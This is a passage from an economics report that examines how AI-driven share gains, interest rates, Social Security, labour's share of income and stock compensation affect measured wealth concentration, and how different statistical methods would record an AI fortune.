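P is the price, D is what the asset pays its owner each year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. That return is the interest rate on safe assets plus an extra amount for risk.

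Suppose the founder keeps all her shares and the company starts paying out its profit, which gives her $30 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, her shares are worth $1 billion. Their value could double if investors came to expect $60 million a year, or if the discount rate fell to 1.5%.

If the profits do double, she can spend twice as much every year. If the discount rate halves instead, she still gets $30 million a year, even if she sells everything and reinvests the $2 billion at 1.5%. She gains only if she sells shares to spend the money, and whoever buys them has to pay twice as much for the same income.

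Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-price redistribution*, turned this idea into a measure. For price rises that don't come from higher payouts, a person's gain is approximately

gain = sum over all years of R⁻ᵗ × net salesₜ × price deviationₜ

Here net sales are what the person sells minus what they buy in year t. The price deviation is how far the price exceeds what it would have been if it had grown only as fast as payouts, and R⁻ᵗ discounts later years. Someone who never buys or sells gains nothing, and buyers lose.

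They applied the measure to records of Norwegians' transactions from 1994 to 2019. Higher valuations added 44.5% to the wealth of the wealthiest 1% (including the value of their future earnings), but their gain by this measure was only 3.1%. Young people lost on average, mainly because they had to buy homes at higher prices.

The 3.1% figure isn't a good guide to AI fortunes. It excludes any benefit from rising dividends, which go to everyone who holds the shares. Norwegian share valuations also rose much less than Norwegian housing valuations, and less than US share valuations.

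For American shares, Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, estimated how much each cause contributed to the rise in their value between 1989 and 2017:

| Cause | Part of the rise |
| --- | --- |
| Shareholders getting a larger part of what companies produce, mostly at workers' expense | 40% |
| Economic growth | 25% |
| Investors requiring less extra return for risk | 21% |
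| Lower interest rates | 14% |

About two-thirds of the rise therefore came from higher payouts, or the expectation of them, and one-third from lower discount rates. Campbell and colleagues cite another estimate, by Eeckhout, that puts the split at 80% and 20%. But both estimates are long-run results. According to Fagereng and colleagues, a key finding in finance is that changes in discount rates account for most fluctuations in asset prices. So the split could be quite different for an AI boom that has lasted only a few years.

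### How much did interest rates matter for top shares?

Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues (2021), in *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates*, give interest rates a bigger role. They use duration, the average time until an asset's payments arrive, with larger payments counting for more:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in the interest rate

If interest rates fall by one percentage point, an asset with a duration of 30 years gains about 30% in value, while a bank deposit gains almost nothing. Rich households own more shares and businesses, which have long durations. In one model, falling rates account for 95% of the rise in the top 10%'s share of financial wealth between 1983 and 2019, and 57% of the rise in the top 1%'s share.

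This is hard to reconcile with the finding that lower interest rates explain only 14% of the rise in share values. The discrepancy may arise partly because the model treats every change in rates as permanent. If investors expected rates to recover, prices would have reacted less.

They don't conclude that the gains were only on paper, though. Older people who already owned assets gained, while young people found it harder to save for retirement. The estimated loss for people born in the 2000s is more than 8% of their lifetime consumption.

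*Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026) offers a very different explanation. It estimates that unlisted firms' share of the value of American companies' patents, after subtracting research costs, rose from 16.5% in 1979 to 38.9% in 2015. In the paper's model, only the top 1% can invest in these firms, and this accounts for half to two-thirds of the rise in the top 1%'s wealth share since 1979. Similarly, Anthropic's value passed $900 billion before ordinary investors could buy its shares directly.

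Each model probably overstates the effect of its main cause. Their estimates add up to between 107% and 124% of the rise in the top 1%'s share, although they cover slightly different years. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist also assume that nobody outside the top 1% has access to innovative private firms, which exaggerates the effect if employees with stock options gain too. They had no market prices for unlisted firms' patents, so they inferred the values from listed firms' patents with similar characteristics.

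Falling interest rates probably don't explain the rise in AI share prices, because most of it came after 2022, when rates were much higher than in the previous decade. More likely, investors expect large profits or require less extra return for risk. AI gains are therefore harder to dismiss as paper gains than the gains of earlier decades, though prices could fall if the profits don't arrive.

### Security, borrowing and influence

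A founder who never sells her shares may still benefit when their price rises for reasons unrelated to profits, because she could sell them if she got into financial trouble. When Fagereng and colleagues allowed for the risk of losing income, their estimate of the average Norwegian's gain rose by about $2,300, because people tend to sell assets when they most need the money.

She could also borrow against her shares, and the amount depends on what she owns rather than what she sells. Allowing for limits on borrowing changed the average gain in each age group by less than $2,000. This result is weak evidence about billionaires, although the four richest Californian founders have pledged very few of their shares as collateral.

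Influence is a stronger reason to count the full market value. A lower discount rate raises the prices of most long-lived assets, so a doubled fortune may not buy more land or more of other companies. But it pays for about twice as many lawyers, lobbyists and campaign advertisements. The money Sergey Brin gave to oppose California's wealth tax was small compared with his fortune. A measure of lifetime consumption doesn't capture this influence. Fagereng and colleagues note that their formula would need another term if people care about the market value of their assets for its own sake, and they don't try to estimate that term.

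The right measure depends on the question. Payouts and share sales matter most for differences in living standards, while market value is a better guide to who could finance a political campaign or buy a newspaper.

### Should Social Security count as wealth?

Lower interest rates also raise the value of a pension. Most measures of wealth include private pensions but leave out Social Security, the federal retirement programme. According to *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality* (Catherine, Miller and Sarin, 2025), including Social Security removes most of the rise in top wealth shares. The paper estimates that Americans' Social Security wealth rose from $7.2 trillion in 1989 to $40.6 trillion in 2019.

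They calculate the present value of the benefits that retirees report in the SCF. For workers, they simulate 10,000 possible careers for each age and sex in each survey year, apply the benefit rules, and count the part of future benefits that workers have already earned by paying payroll taxes.

Counting Social Security as wealth lowers the level of top wealth shares because the program replaces a much larger share of income for low earners than for high earners. Benefits equal 90% of the lowest slice of a worker's average earnings but 15% of the highest slice, and earnings above a cap don't count. By 2019, Social Security made up 49% of the wealth of the bottom 90%, up from 26% in 1989.

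The effect on the trend depends on the assumptions. This table shows the top 1%'s share of wealth from the 2023 draft by Catherine and colleagues. The published figures are very similar.

| Treatment of Social Security | 1989 | 2019 | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 25.3% | 31.7% | 6.4 |
| Discounted at the interest rates on government bonds | 21.7% | 23.2% | 1.5 |
| With an adjustment for economic risk | 22.0% | 24.0% | 2.0 |
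| Risk adjustment and benefit cuts of up to 40% | 22.3% | 25.8% | 3.5 |
| Risk adjustment and 3 points added to the discount rate | 23.0% | 26.7% | 3.7 |
| Risk adjustment, minus future payroll taxes | 23.9% | 23.9% | About 0 |

The fourth and fifth rows account for two common objections: Congress could cut benefits, since the programme's trust fund is running out, and people can't sell their benefits or borrow against them. Even with these pessimistic assumptions, the top share rises by little more than half as much as it does without Social Security. Catherine and colleagues point out that private businesses are also hard to sell, but they applied no similar discount to those businesses.

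Another objection is that people can't leave their Social Security benefits to their children. The reply is that retirees with benefits can spend less of their other savings and leave more to their heirs, and that widows and children received $141 billion of survivor benefits in 2022. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Why Social Security Is Essential to Measuring Wealth Inequality*, Catherine adds that a country with personal retirement accounts instead of Social Security would look more equal in the usual statistics, because those accounts would count as wealth.

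The hardest objection is that lower interest rates account for nearly half of the growth in Social Security wealth but don't make anyone's monthly cheque bigger. If a founder who never sells gains nothing from a lower discount rate, neither does a worker who can't sell their benefits. Catherine and colleagues answer that standard measures already count the effect of lower rates on rich people's shares, so they should count it for Social Security as well. This is a good argument for treating the two alike, but a researcher could also do that by leaving the effect out of both.

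Their result may also be different today because interest rates have risen since 2019, which lowers the present value of future benefits. In the table, adding 3 percentage points to the discount rate raises the top 1%'s share in 2019 from 24.0% to 26.7%, with no change in anyone's shareholdings or benefits. A similar calculation for 2026 would probably show a larger rise in concentration since 2019 than the standard measures do.

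Including Social Security would hardly shrink the measured rise in the top 1%'s share during a new AI boom either. In the earlier example of a country with $100 trillion of wealth, the top 1% received 60% of $10 trillion of new AI wealth, and their share rose by 2.7 points. If we add $40 trillion of Social Security wealth, of which the top 1% hold 1%, their share starts much lower, at 21.7%, but AI still raises it by 2.6 points. Social Security offset the rise in top shares between 1989 and 2019 because Social Security wealth was growing quickly, and it won't do that in an AI boom unless benefits grow or interest rates fall again.

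## Labour's share of national income

Tax data on top incomes take years to arrive, and even the extended AS series ends in 2022. Labour's share of income comes out about five weeks after each quarter ends, so it may be the first statistic to change if companies replace workers with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that workers received 52.8% of output in the second quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

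### Two official series

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates labour's share by dividing labour compensation by the value of what businesses produce. Compensation means wages, employers' contributions to benefits, payroll taxes and an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work. The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP. It excludes government, nonprofits and the rental value of owner-occupied homes, so the 52.8% figure is not labour's share of GDP, although *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) and others described it that way.

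The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a broader figure, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income (all income from production in the United States, before depreciation). It includes government employees but counts none of the self-employed's income as pay. This share fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), and to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), workers are on track to get less than half for 2026 as a whole. That would be the second such year since records began in 1929, not the first as the article reports, because an earlier FRED table gives 49.5% for 1929 itself.

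The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) often revises its figures. Its first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1%, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and it later cut this to 53.7%. In November, after the Bureau of Economic Analysis had revised its accounts back to 2021, the BLS reported 53.0% for the third quarter and called that the lowest in the series, so the record low of 52.8% reported in September for the second quarter can no longer stand. The next revision is due on 8 December.

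The two series also use different totals. The BLS starts from GDP and the BEA from domestic income, which should be equal but aren't. In Federal Reserve accounts published in January 2026, the difference was about zero in 2022 but $389 billion, or 1.2% of GDP, in the third quarter of 2025. If the whole difference were an error in business output, it would lower the BLS share by about 0.9 percentage points.

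### What moved the share in 2026

Total pay is hourly pay times hours, and the value of output is price times quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (price of output × output per hour)

so, approximately,

growth of the labour share = growth of hourly pay − growth of productivity − growth of prices

In the September release, hourly pay in the whole business sector rose at an annual rate of 2.4% in the second quarter, productivity at 1.2% and output prices at 7.4%. These rates imply that the labour share fell at an annual rate of 6.2%, or about 0.8 percentage points in one quarter. Productivity growth accounted for only a fifth of that fall, and hours rose slightly. If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, productivity should rise unusually fast and hours should fall.

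Over the year to mid-2026, hourly pay rose 3.5%, productivity 2.1% and prices 4.7%. Productivity growth was about the same as its average since 1947, but it was unusual for pay not to keep up with prices. Roytburg (2026) says in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that oil drove inflation that spring and summer. So the September record probably had more to do with inflation than with automation.

### Pay and profit of the self-employed

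The income of freelancers and other pass-through owners mixes pay and profit. The BLS separates the two by assuming that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees.

Suppose employees average $50 an hour, and a freelance programmer who uses AI to do the work of a small team makes $300,000 in 2,000 hours. The BLS counts $100,000 of this as labour income and the rest as profit. The BEA's share counts none of it as pay. If a company paid her $300,000 as an employee, both would count all of it. Both measures can therefore fall when skilled people leave their jobs to work for themselves, even if nobody earns less. Such moves may be getting more common. LongYield (2026), in *AI*, a finance newsletter, cites data from the software company Carta in which solo founders started about 24% of new American start-ups in 2019 and over 36% by mid-2025.

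The BLS figures can also overstate labour income. If a copywriter loses most of her clients to AI but still works 2,000 hours a year and earns $20,000, the BLS figures record $100,000 of labour income and an $80,000 loss for her. If AI hurt freelancers more than employees, much of the damage to workers would not appear in this series.

### Stock that counts as wages

AI companies pay staff partly in stock units, which are promises of shares that the employee receives (or "vests") after staying for a set time. Tax rules and the payroll records behind the national accounts both treat the shares' value on the vesting day as wages.

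Suppose an engineer gets 10,000 units when the shares are worth $10, and they vest when the shares are worth $83. Her recorded wages are $830,000. Of that, $100,000 is what the company offered her and $730,000 is the rise in the share price. An investor who bought 10,000 shares on the day she got the units would have a capital gain of $730,000, which national income excludes.

The company can deduct the $830,000, so recorded profit falls as recorded wages rise. A boom in AI shares therefore pushes the labour share up, even though most of the extra recorded wages go to people who are already well paid. The BLS method adds slightly to this effect because it assigns the self-employed the average hourly pay of employees. When a large amount of stock vests at an AI company, the estimated pay of self-employed workers such as plumbers also rises.

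Anthropic's options and unvested stock were worth about $260 billion at the offering price. If all of that became wages evenly over four years, it would add $65 billion a year, or 0.2% of a GDP of about $33 trillion. But unlisted companies often make vesting depend on a stock market listing, so several years of gains can become wages in a single quarter. Quarterly figures are expressed as annual rates, so $65 billion in one quarter would count as $260 billion and raise the labour share by 0.8 percentage points, before the share fell back the next quarter.

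Founders usually buy their shares when the company is worth almost nothing, so their gains never count as wages. Some employee options also produce only capital gains if the employee keeps the shares for long enough. Two people at the same company can therefore make the same amount from the same shares, with only one person's gain counted as labour income.

### Gross and net shares

Both official series are gross shares, because they divide labour income by output before depreciation. A net share leaves out the output that only replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment. Depreciation is roughly a sixth of American GDP, so a gross labour share of 50.9% corresponds to a net share of about 61%.

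AI could make the two shares move differently, because chips lose value much faster than buildings do. For example, in an economy with output of 100, depreciation of 16 and wages of 52, companies might install servers that cost 35, add 10 to yearly output and require 1 more in wages to run.

| | Output | Depreciation | Wages | Gross labour share | Net labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
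| Before | 100 | 16 | 52 | 52.0% | 61.9% |
| Servers last 10 years | 110 | 19.5 | 53 | 48.2% | 58.6% |
| Servers last 5 years | 110 | 23 | 53 | 48.2% | 60.9% |
| Servers last 4 years | 110 | 24.75 | 53 | 48.2% | 62.2% |

The gross share falls by 3.8 points however long the servers last. The net share falls by 3.3 points if they last ten years and by 1.0 point if they last five. It rises if they last four, because replacing them uses up almost all their earnings and leaves their owners a profit of only 0.25.

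A record low in labour's share of gross income is weaker evidence of a shift towards owners when companies are spending heavily on short-lived equipment, because gross income includes the depreciation of that equipment. The net share subtracts depreciation, but statisticians have to assume how long equipment such as AI chips lasts. If they assume five years and the chips are obsolete after four, they understate depreciation and overstate owners' income.

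Buying imported servers doesn't affect either share much. Roytburg cites net imports of large computers at a yearly rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. The price of an imported server is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so GDP doesn't change. The labour share changes later, when the server starts to generate income.

### From the labour share to the top 1%

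A one-point fall in labour's share of national income would raise the top 1%'s share by a full point only if the top 1% got all of the extra profit and lost none of the wages. More generally:

rise in top share = fall in labour share × (k − w)

Here k is the part of the extra profit that goes to the top 1%, and w is the part of the lost wages that they would have earned. PSZ allocate a third of companies' retained earnings to the top 1%, and AS allocate 28%. If w is 10%, a five-point fall in the labour share raises the top 1%'s share of income by about 1.2 points with PSZ's figure as k, and by 0.9 points with AS's.

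Ownership can make k much smaller. The top 1% get only 6–10% of pension funds' investment income in the two series, so if AI's profits went entirely to pension funds, the top 1%'s share would hardly change. Profits that belong to foreigners aren't part of US national income. Suppose 1% of national income moves from American wages to foreign owners, and the top 1% start with 19% of the total. They lose wages equal to 0.1% of the original national income, but the total also shrinks, so their share rises slightly, to 18.9 ÷ 99, or 19.1%. Profits that American AI companies earn abroad add to US national income but not to the domestic output used to calculate the official labour shares.

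Wage inequality can matter just as much. If labour keeps 62% of national income but the top 1%'s share of wages rises from 10% to 12%, their share of national income rises by 1.2 points, the same as in the five-point example. LongYield puts the median total pay of AI and machine-learning engineers at large American technology companies at more than $450,000 in 2025, up from about $260,000 in 2022. Some of that increase probably again comes from rising share prices.

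Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, model two opposing effects of AI on inequality. AI narrows the performance gaps between workers who do the same task. In one study of customer support, novices solved 35% more problems with AI, while the best agents gained nothing. But when skill is less scarce, more of the value goes to owners of data, computing power and distribution networks, and ownership of these is much more concentrated than skill. In the model, inequality falls if AI is a cheap commodity, but it can rise if AI is proprietary, particularly if successful companies share their profits with their own staff, because this widens the pay gap between companies.

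The model can't show which outcome is more likely. Chen and Meng fitted it to six figures, and one of them, itself a change in inequality, largely determines the direction of the result. They say the model identifies "the mechanism, not the verdict". They also say that testing it would require data, not yet available at scale, on workers who do the same task in the same occupation.

A loss-making start-up can raise the labour share. If a company pays $5 billion in wages and loses $2 billion, it adds $3 billion to output, and its labour share is 167%. Its founders could become billionaires in the same year without affecting this figure, because national income excludes unrealized gains. National accounts treat spending on software development as investment, which removes some of these losses.

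### Did AI cause the fall?

Most of the decline in labour's share happened too early for advanced AI to have caused it. Crosby gives a BLS labour share of 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, almost 11 points above the latest figure. In the BEA's annual series, the largest drop since 2021 was from 53.0% to 51.7% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The share fell 0.8 points over the next three years, then 1.3 points from the 2025 average to the third quarter of 2026.

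That latest drop coincided with a surge in profits, which rose by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter and by another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Given the timing, AI could have contributed, but so could oil prices and many other factors.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after companies overhired in the pandemic, and capital spending. This is an informed judgement, not an estimate, but it fits the long decline. Chen and Meng cite an older explanation by David Autor and colleagues, in which "superstar firms" with low labour shares win customers from other companies.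 If one company pays out 70% of its output in wages and an equally large one pays 30%, the average is 50%. If the second grows to 60% of the market, the average drops to 46%, even if neither company replaces any workers. AI could strengthen this effect if it favours the largest companies.

Some direct evidence on AI comes from Europe. LongYield describes an analysis of 238 regions in 21 countries, published by CEPR, a network of economists. Labour's share fell more where AI innovation intensified, most sharply in industrial areas. But the data run from 2000 to 2017, before generative AI, and the correlation could reflect something else about regions that innovate. The regions that invent AI are also not necessarily the ones where companies use it to replace workers. LongYield argues that little about large language models would reverse the pattern. That is possible, but factory automation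 and a chatbot that helps a novice write better affect wages quite differently.

A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research survey of nearly 750 executives, also reported in LongYield, found that AI had raised productivity, mostly in finance and high-skill services, and that extra equipment was not the main reason. LongYield concludes that the gains go to highly skilled workers. The finding doesn't support that conclusion, because how a company became more productive doesn't determine how it divides the gains.

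LongYield also cites an illustration by the investment company BlackRock, in which a 5% cut in labour's share of costs frees $1.17 trillion a year for profits. That amount is consistent with a fall of five percentage points in labour's share of business output, whereas a 5% cut in the wage bill would free only about $650 billion. Competition might also lead companies to pass some of that on to customers as lower prices.

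## How each method would record the same AI fortune

Suppose an AI company has 10 billion shares, and investors have just paid $90 each for some new ones. That makes its post-money valuation $900 billion. It is an unlisted C-corporation with $30 billion of revenue, and it lost $20 billion last year. Four of its owners are:

- the founder, with 2% of the shares, worth $18 billion. She paid almost nothing for them, has never sold any and receives no dividends.
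- employees, whose unvested stock makes up 8%, worth $72 billion.
- a venture fund, with 10%, worth $90 billion. It holds a third of this through a vehicle in the Cayman Islands.
- a pension fund, with 1%, worth $9 billion.

To keep the comparison simple, assume that $90 is the right price both now and after the company lists.

### Before the listing

| Method | Founder ($18 billion) | Employees ($72 billion) | Venture fund ($90 billion) | Pension fund ($9 billion) |
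| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalized tax data | $0 | $0 | $0 | Part of pension wealth |
| SCF | Not in the survey | Mostly left out | Whatever its investors report | Retirement accounts only |
| DFA | Added from the *Forbes* 400 | Mostly left out | Based on the SCF | Part of pension wealth |
| Rich list | About $18 billion | $0 | Only very rich investors | $0 |
| PSZ income | Part of all companies' retained profits | $0 until the stock vests | Close to $0 for most investors | Income of people with funded pensions |
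| AS income | About $0 | $0 until the stock vests | About $0 | Income of everyone with a pension |

The zeros in the first row have a precedent in Dell, which paid no dividends in 2016. The method of Smith and colleagues therefore valued its shares at zero, while Saez and Zucman valued them at $61 billion.

Scaling the wealth of the top 400 to match the *Forbes* list adds the founder's $18 billion to the group's total. But her tax return looks ordinary, so the correction probably raises the recorded wealth of other billionaires instead of hers. It also leaves out the wealth of an early employee whose vested shares are worth too little for the list. Similarly, about 100 members of two families own Cargill, but Saez and Zucman found only ten of them on the *Forbes* 400 in 2016 and concede that their own series also understates the wealth of the rest.

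The early employee could be in the SCF, but the DFA may not count all his wealth. Batty and colleagues value unlisted shares at the average of what the owner thinks they are worth and what they cost. If his shares are worth $50 million and cost nothing, they count as $25 million. If an investor has just bought $50 million of the same shares, they count as the full $50 million. Batty and colleagues found in 2020 that using only market values or only costs barely changed their results, but no AI start-up was then worth hundreds of billions.

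The founder's part of the company's loss is $400 million, and neither income series assigns it to her. As Piketty and colleagues explain, both series pool the retained profits of all C-corporations and divide the total among shareholders. Suppose the pool is $600 billion after subtracting this company's loss, and all the shares together are worth $60 trillion. If PSZ estimate her wealth correctly, they assign her $180 million of income for shares in a company that made no profit. Without the loss, the pool would be $620 billion and they would assign her $186 million. The loss lowers her measured income by $6 million and also lowers the measured income of shareholders who own none of the company. AS divide the pool according to dividends and realized gains, so they assign her nothing.

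If the company were a partnership, the $400 million loss would appear on her tax return. PSZ would then cancel it, as they do all partners' losses, even though this one is real.

The offshore part of the venture fund's stake is the hardest to trace. Its investors could be foreigners, American pension funds or rich Americans. In 2011, 11% of partnerships' ordinary business income went to partners whom researchers could not identify. Later work cited by Piketty and colleagues found that these partners were mostly companies in tax havens. Pension funds may own some of these companies, but the wealth that individual Americans hold in tax havens is extremely concentrated.

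In 2026, the national balance sheet began to include Americans' shares in foreign hedge funds and private debt funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Release Highlights*. The 2026 notes list no similar change for venture funds.

### How much of the company is in the national total?

Capitalization and the DFA both divide up a national total, which may contain very little of the company's value. *Corporate Equities by Issuer in the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Ogden, Thomas and Warusawitharana, 2016) explains how the Fed values unlisted C-corporations. The Fed takes the revenues of the largest ones from a *Forbes* list and multiplies them by the ratio of market value to revenue at similar listed companies. It subtracts 25% because unlisted shares are hard to sell, and adds 20% to the total to account for companies too small for the *Forbes* list. It does not use prices from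 funding rounds. Saez and Zucman described much the same approach in 2022.

If similar listed companies are worth three times their revenue, the AI company adds $67.5 billion to the total (30 × 3 × 0.75), before the allowance for smaller companies. It would add $900 billion only if the ratio were 40. The *Forbes* revenues are also annual, and the Fed extrapolates from the latest ones using an index of small listed companies. A funding round that doubled the company's value would therefore not affect the estimate.

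FRED's *All Domestic Sectors; Closely Held C Corporation Corporate Equities* (2026) puts the actual total for all unlisted C-corporations at $3.6 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, which looks small next to the largest AI companies. Anthropic's valuation in May would be 27% of that total.

This error can make other people look poorer. The Fed calculates households' shareholdings by taking the total and subtracting what pension funds, foreigners and other groups own. Suppose those groups report $100 billion of the AI company's shares at the market price. Subtracting that from the recorded total of $67.5 billion leaves households with minus $32.5 billion of the company, so their other shares appear to be worth that much less.

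It also makes the founder seem to gain at other shareholders' expense in the DFA, because the *Forbes* adjustment gives her group a larger part of all shares while the total hardly grows.

### After the listing

The company now lists at $90 a share. In the first year, the founder sells 1% of her shares for $180 million, $20 billion of employees' stock vests, and the venture fund sells the $60 billion of shares it holds onshore. We assume that the onshore investors are all American taxpayers and that the fund's shares cost almost nothing. The pension fund sells nothing, and its treatment stays the same.

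| Method | Founder | Employees | Venture fund's onshore investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalized tax data | $0.7 billion | $0 for the vested shares | About $220 billion, for one year |
| SCF | Not in the survey | Vested shares at market value | Whatever they bought with the money |
| DFA | Added from the *Forbes* 400 | Vested shares, at first by extrapolation | The same, at first by extrapolation |
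| Rich list | $18 billion, from filings | Only the largest holdings | Only very rich investors |
| PSZ income | Part of all companies' retained profits | $20 billion of wages | A larger part of retained profits |
| AS income | A tiny part of retained profits | $20 billion of wages | A larger part of retained profits |

The capitalized figures, which multiply realized gains by 3.7 (the 2016 multiple), show the founder with less than 4% of her true wealth. The same multiple makes the fund's investors, who have $60 billion, look almost four times as rich as they are. The next year they have no gains from the company to report, so most of that wealth disappears from the estimate. PSZ average gains over several years, so the jump is smaller but lasts longer.

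The income series captures employees' gains much better than the founder's, because vested stock counts as wages. Those wages also reduce the retained profits that both series divide among shareholders.

The biggest change is in the national total. The Fed values listed companies at their share price, so the company's recorded value rises from $67.5 billion to as much as $900 billion in one quarter, although its actual value has not changed. In the DFA, the early employee's $25 million also becomes $50 million once a survey records his shares as listed.

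A similar effect may have contributed to the record top share in the DFA. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and was soon worth more than $2 trillion. Suppose the Fed had previously counted very little of that value, and its model assigns 55 cents of each extra dollar of shares to the top 1%. The listing alone could then have added up to 0.2 percentage points to the top 1%'s share, or about a quarter of the rise from 31.7% to 32.5%. This is an upper estimate because it assumes American households own all of SpaceX's shares.

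The total can omit some of a listed company's shares, because some founders hold a separate class that carries extra votes and does not trade. In a preliminary notice on 30 November, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) said the next release would add such shares for several large public companies. The revision goes back to the third quarter of 2004, when Google listed with such shares, though the notice does not name any companies.

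The methods also differ in how quickly they would record the listing. A daily rich list would show it almost at once, and the DFA would include the company about 11 weeks after the end of the quarter. The SCF would probably first cover it in 2028, with results in 2029. The tax-based series could take even longer, since the latest one stops in 2022.

### How large a change could the data detect?

The top 1% held $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. That was 31.7% of household wealth, so the total was about $173 trillion. This example assumes that AI companies gain $3 trillion in value and nothing else changes. It also assumes that the top 0.001%, about 1,400 households, start with 6% of household wealth. That share is a guess, but the richest 400 alone held about 4.1% in 2025, according to Balkir and colleagues.

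| | Top 1% | Top 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share before the gain | 31.7% | 6% |
| Part of the $3 trillion that the group receives | 90% | 50% |
| Share after the gain | 32.7% | 6.7% |
| Rise in share (percentage points) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Growth of the group's wealth | 5% | 14% |

Saez and Zucman's estimate of the top 1%'s share in 2016 differed from Smith and colleagues' by 2.6 percentage points. That gap is much bigger than the one-point rise, but it wouldn't hide the rise if each series had the same errors every year. The DFA's errors are more of a problem because they averaged 1.1 points when Batty and colleagues left out a survey. The SCF alone could also miss a one-point change.

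The real effect may well be smaller than one point, because assuming that 90% of the gain goes to the top 1% leaves little for pension funds, foreign investors and people who hold index funds. If the top 1% received 60% of the gain, the rise would be 0.5 points.

Until the next survey, the DFA would probably record even less. If the AI companies were all private and the national total included 7.5% of their gain, as in the example, the top 1%'s recorded share would rise by about 0.03 points. If the companies were all publicly listed, it would rise by about 0.4 points, less than half of the actual one-point rise. This again assumes that the top 1% get 55 cents of each extra dollar of shares.

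Other changes in wealth could easily hide the rest. Household net worth rose by $6.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, mostly because share prices rose, according to PYMNTS's *US Household Wealth Reaches Record $180 Trillion*. Campbell and colleagues calculate that capital gains in 2021 were $16.2 trillion, or 94% of net national income.

Estimates of private business wealth can move almost as much. In FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Closely Held Corporate Equities; Liability, Level* (2026), the value of unlisted companies rose by $2.8 trillion, or 23%, in the second quarter of 2026. Unlisted C-corporations account for only about $0.6 trillion of this gain, so most of it must come from S-corporations. At the same 55 cents per dollar, the gain would add about 0.3 points to the top 1%'s share. The Fed said in November that it is also revising the S-corporation figures from 2023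 onwards, which may erase some of the gain.

The AI effect is easier to detect in the top 0.001%, provided the series uses *Forbes* or share filings. Leaving *Forbes* out lowered Smith and colleagues' 2016 estimate for this group by 0.9 percentage points, more than the AI effect in the table. If *Forbes* overstated every fortune by the same percentage, the group's measured wealth would be too high but would still grow by about 14%.

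But if Elon Musk's fortune, which CBS News reports as $668 billion, fell by half, that alone would cancel about a quarter of the rise in the group's share.

### Which disputes matter for AI?

The argument over interest rates matters little for a founder who owns almost nothing but shares. Tax evasion also matters little, because an unrealized gain is not hidden income.

The dispute between PSZ and AS has little effect on the trend for AI companies that are C-corporations. Suppose these companies start to earn and retain an extra $100 billion a year in an economy with $25 trillion of national income. In either series, using their 2019 shares, the top 1%'s pretax share would rise by about 0.06 percentage points. The two series would still differ in level by about 5 percentage points. The main exception is depreciation of data-centre equipment owned by partnerships, which could make the two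 trends diverge.

A method is at serious risk of missing an AI trend if it values private companies by their revenue, relies on dividends to find their owners, or assumes that each wealth group gains from AI shares as it did from shares in the past. A method is most likely to show a false trend when a company lists or a fund sells its stake, because measured wealth can jump without anyone becoming richer.

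For the years of the AI boom, the most useful series is therefore the wealth of the top 0.001%, calculated from each owner's number of shares and the latest price. Researchers should use funding-round prices before a company lists and market prices afterwards, and check how much of any jump comes from the switch. The closest published series is the DFA's top 0.1%, whose share of wealth rose by half a percentage point to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Osmonbekov. SpaceX listed and the estimated value of S-corporations jumped in the same quarter, so the rise is weaker evidence that AI is concentrating wealth than it looks.

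## Separating AI's contribution from other causes

To isolate AI's contribution to a rise in the top share, researchers have to estimate what the share would have been without AI. They can subtract the gains on AI stocks, simulate the economy with a model, or compare people and places that differ in how much AI affects them.

### Subtracting the gains on AI shares

The simplest method removes the wealth that AI created and recalculates the top share:

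AI's contribution = (h − s) × E ÷ (W − E)

W is household wealth and s is the top group's share of it. E is how much more AI shares gained than they would have without AI, and h is the part of E that went to the top group.

In 2025, the value of households' shares rose by $10.31 trillion to $67.77 trillion, and the richest tenth of households owned about 87% of those shares, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. Bloomberg Government reports that the top 1% had 31.7% of all wealth, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, so the richest tenth must have had about 68%.

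Estimates of the gain on AI shares depend on which companies they include. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that households gained $3.8 trillion in 2025 on the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies. JPMorgan's economists put the gain on 30 AI-linked stocks at $5.2 trillion over the year to October 2025 (Axios, *JPMorgan*, 2025).

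Neither estimate includes the return that the companies' shares would have earned without AI, so the table uses three possible returns. The calculations assume that households started with $15 trillion in the seven companies or $20 trillion in the 30, that total wealth was $175 trillion, and that both gains apply to 2025. The last three columns show how many percentage points AI added to the richest tenth's share of wealth.

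| Shares that count as AI | Gain | If they had gained 0% without AI | If 8% | If 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnificent Seven | $3.8 trillion | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
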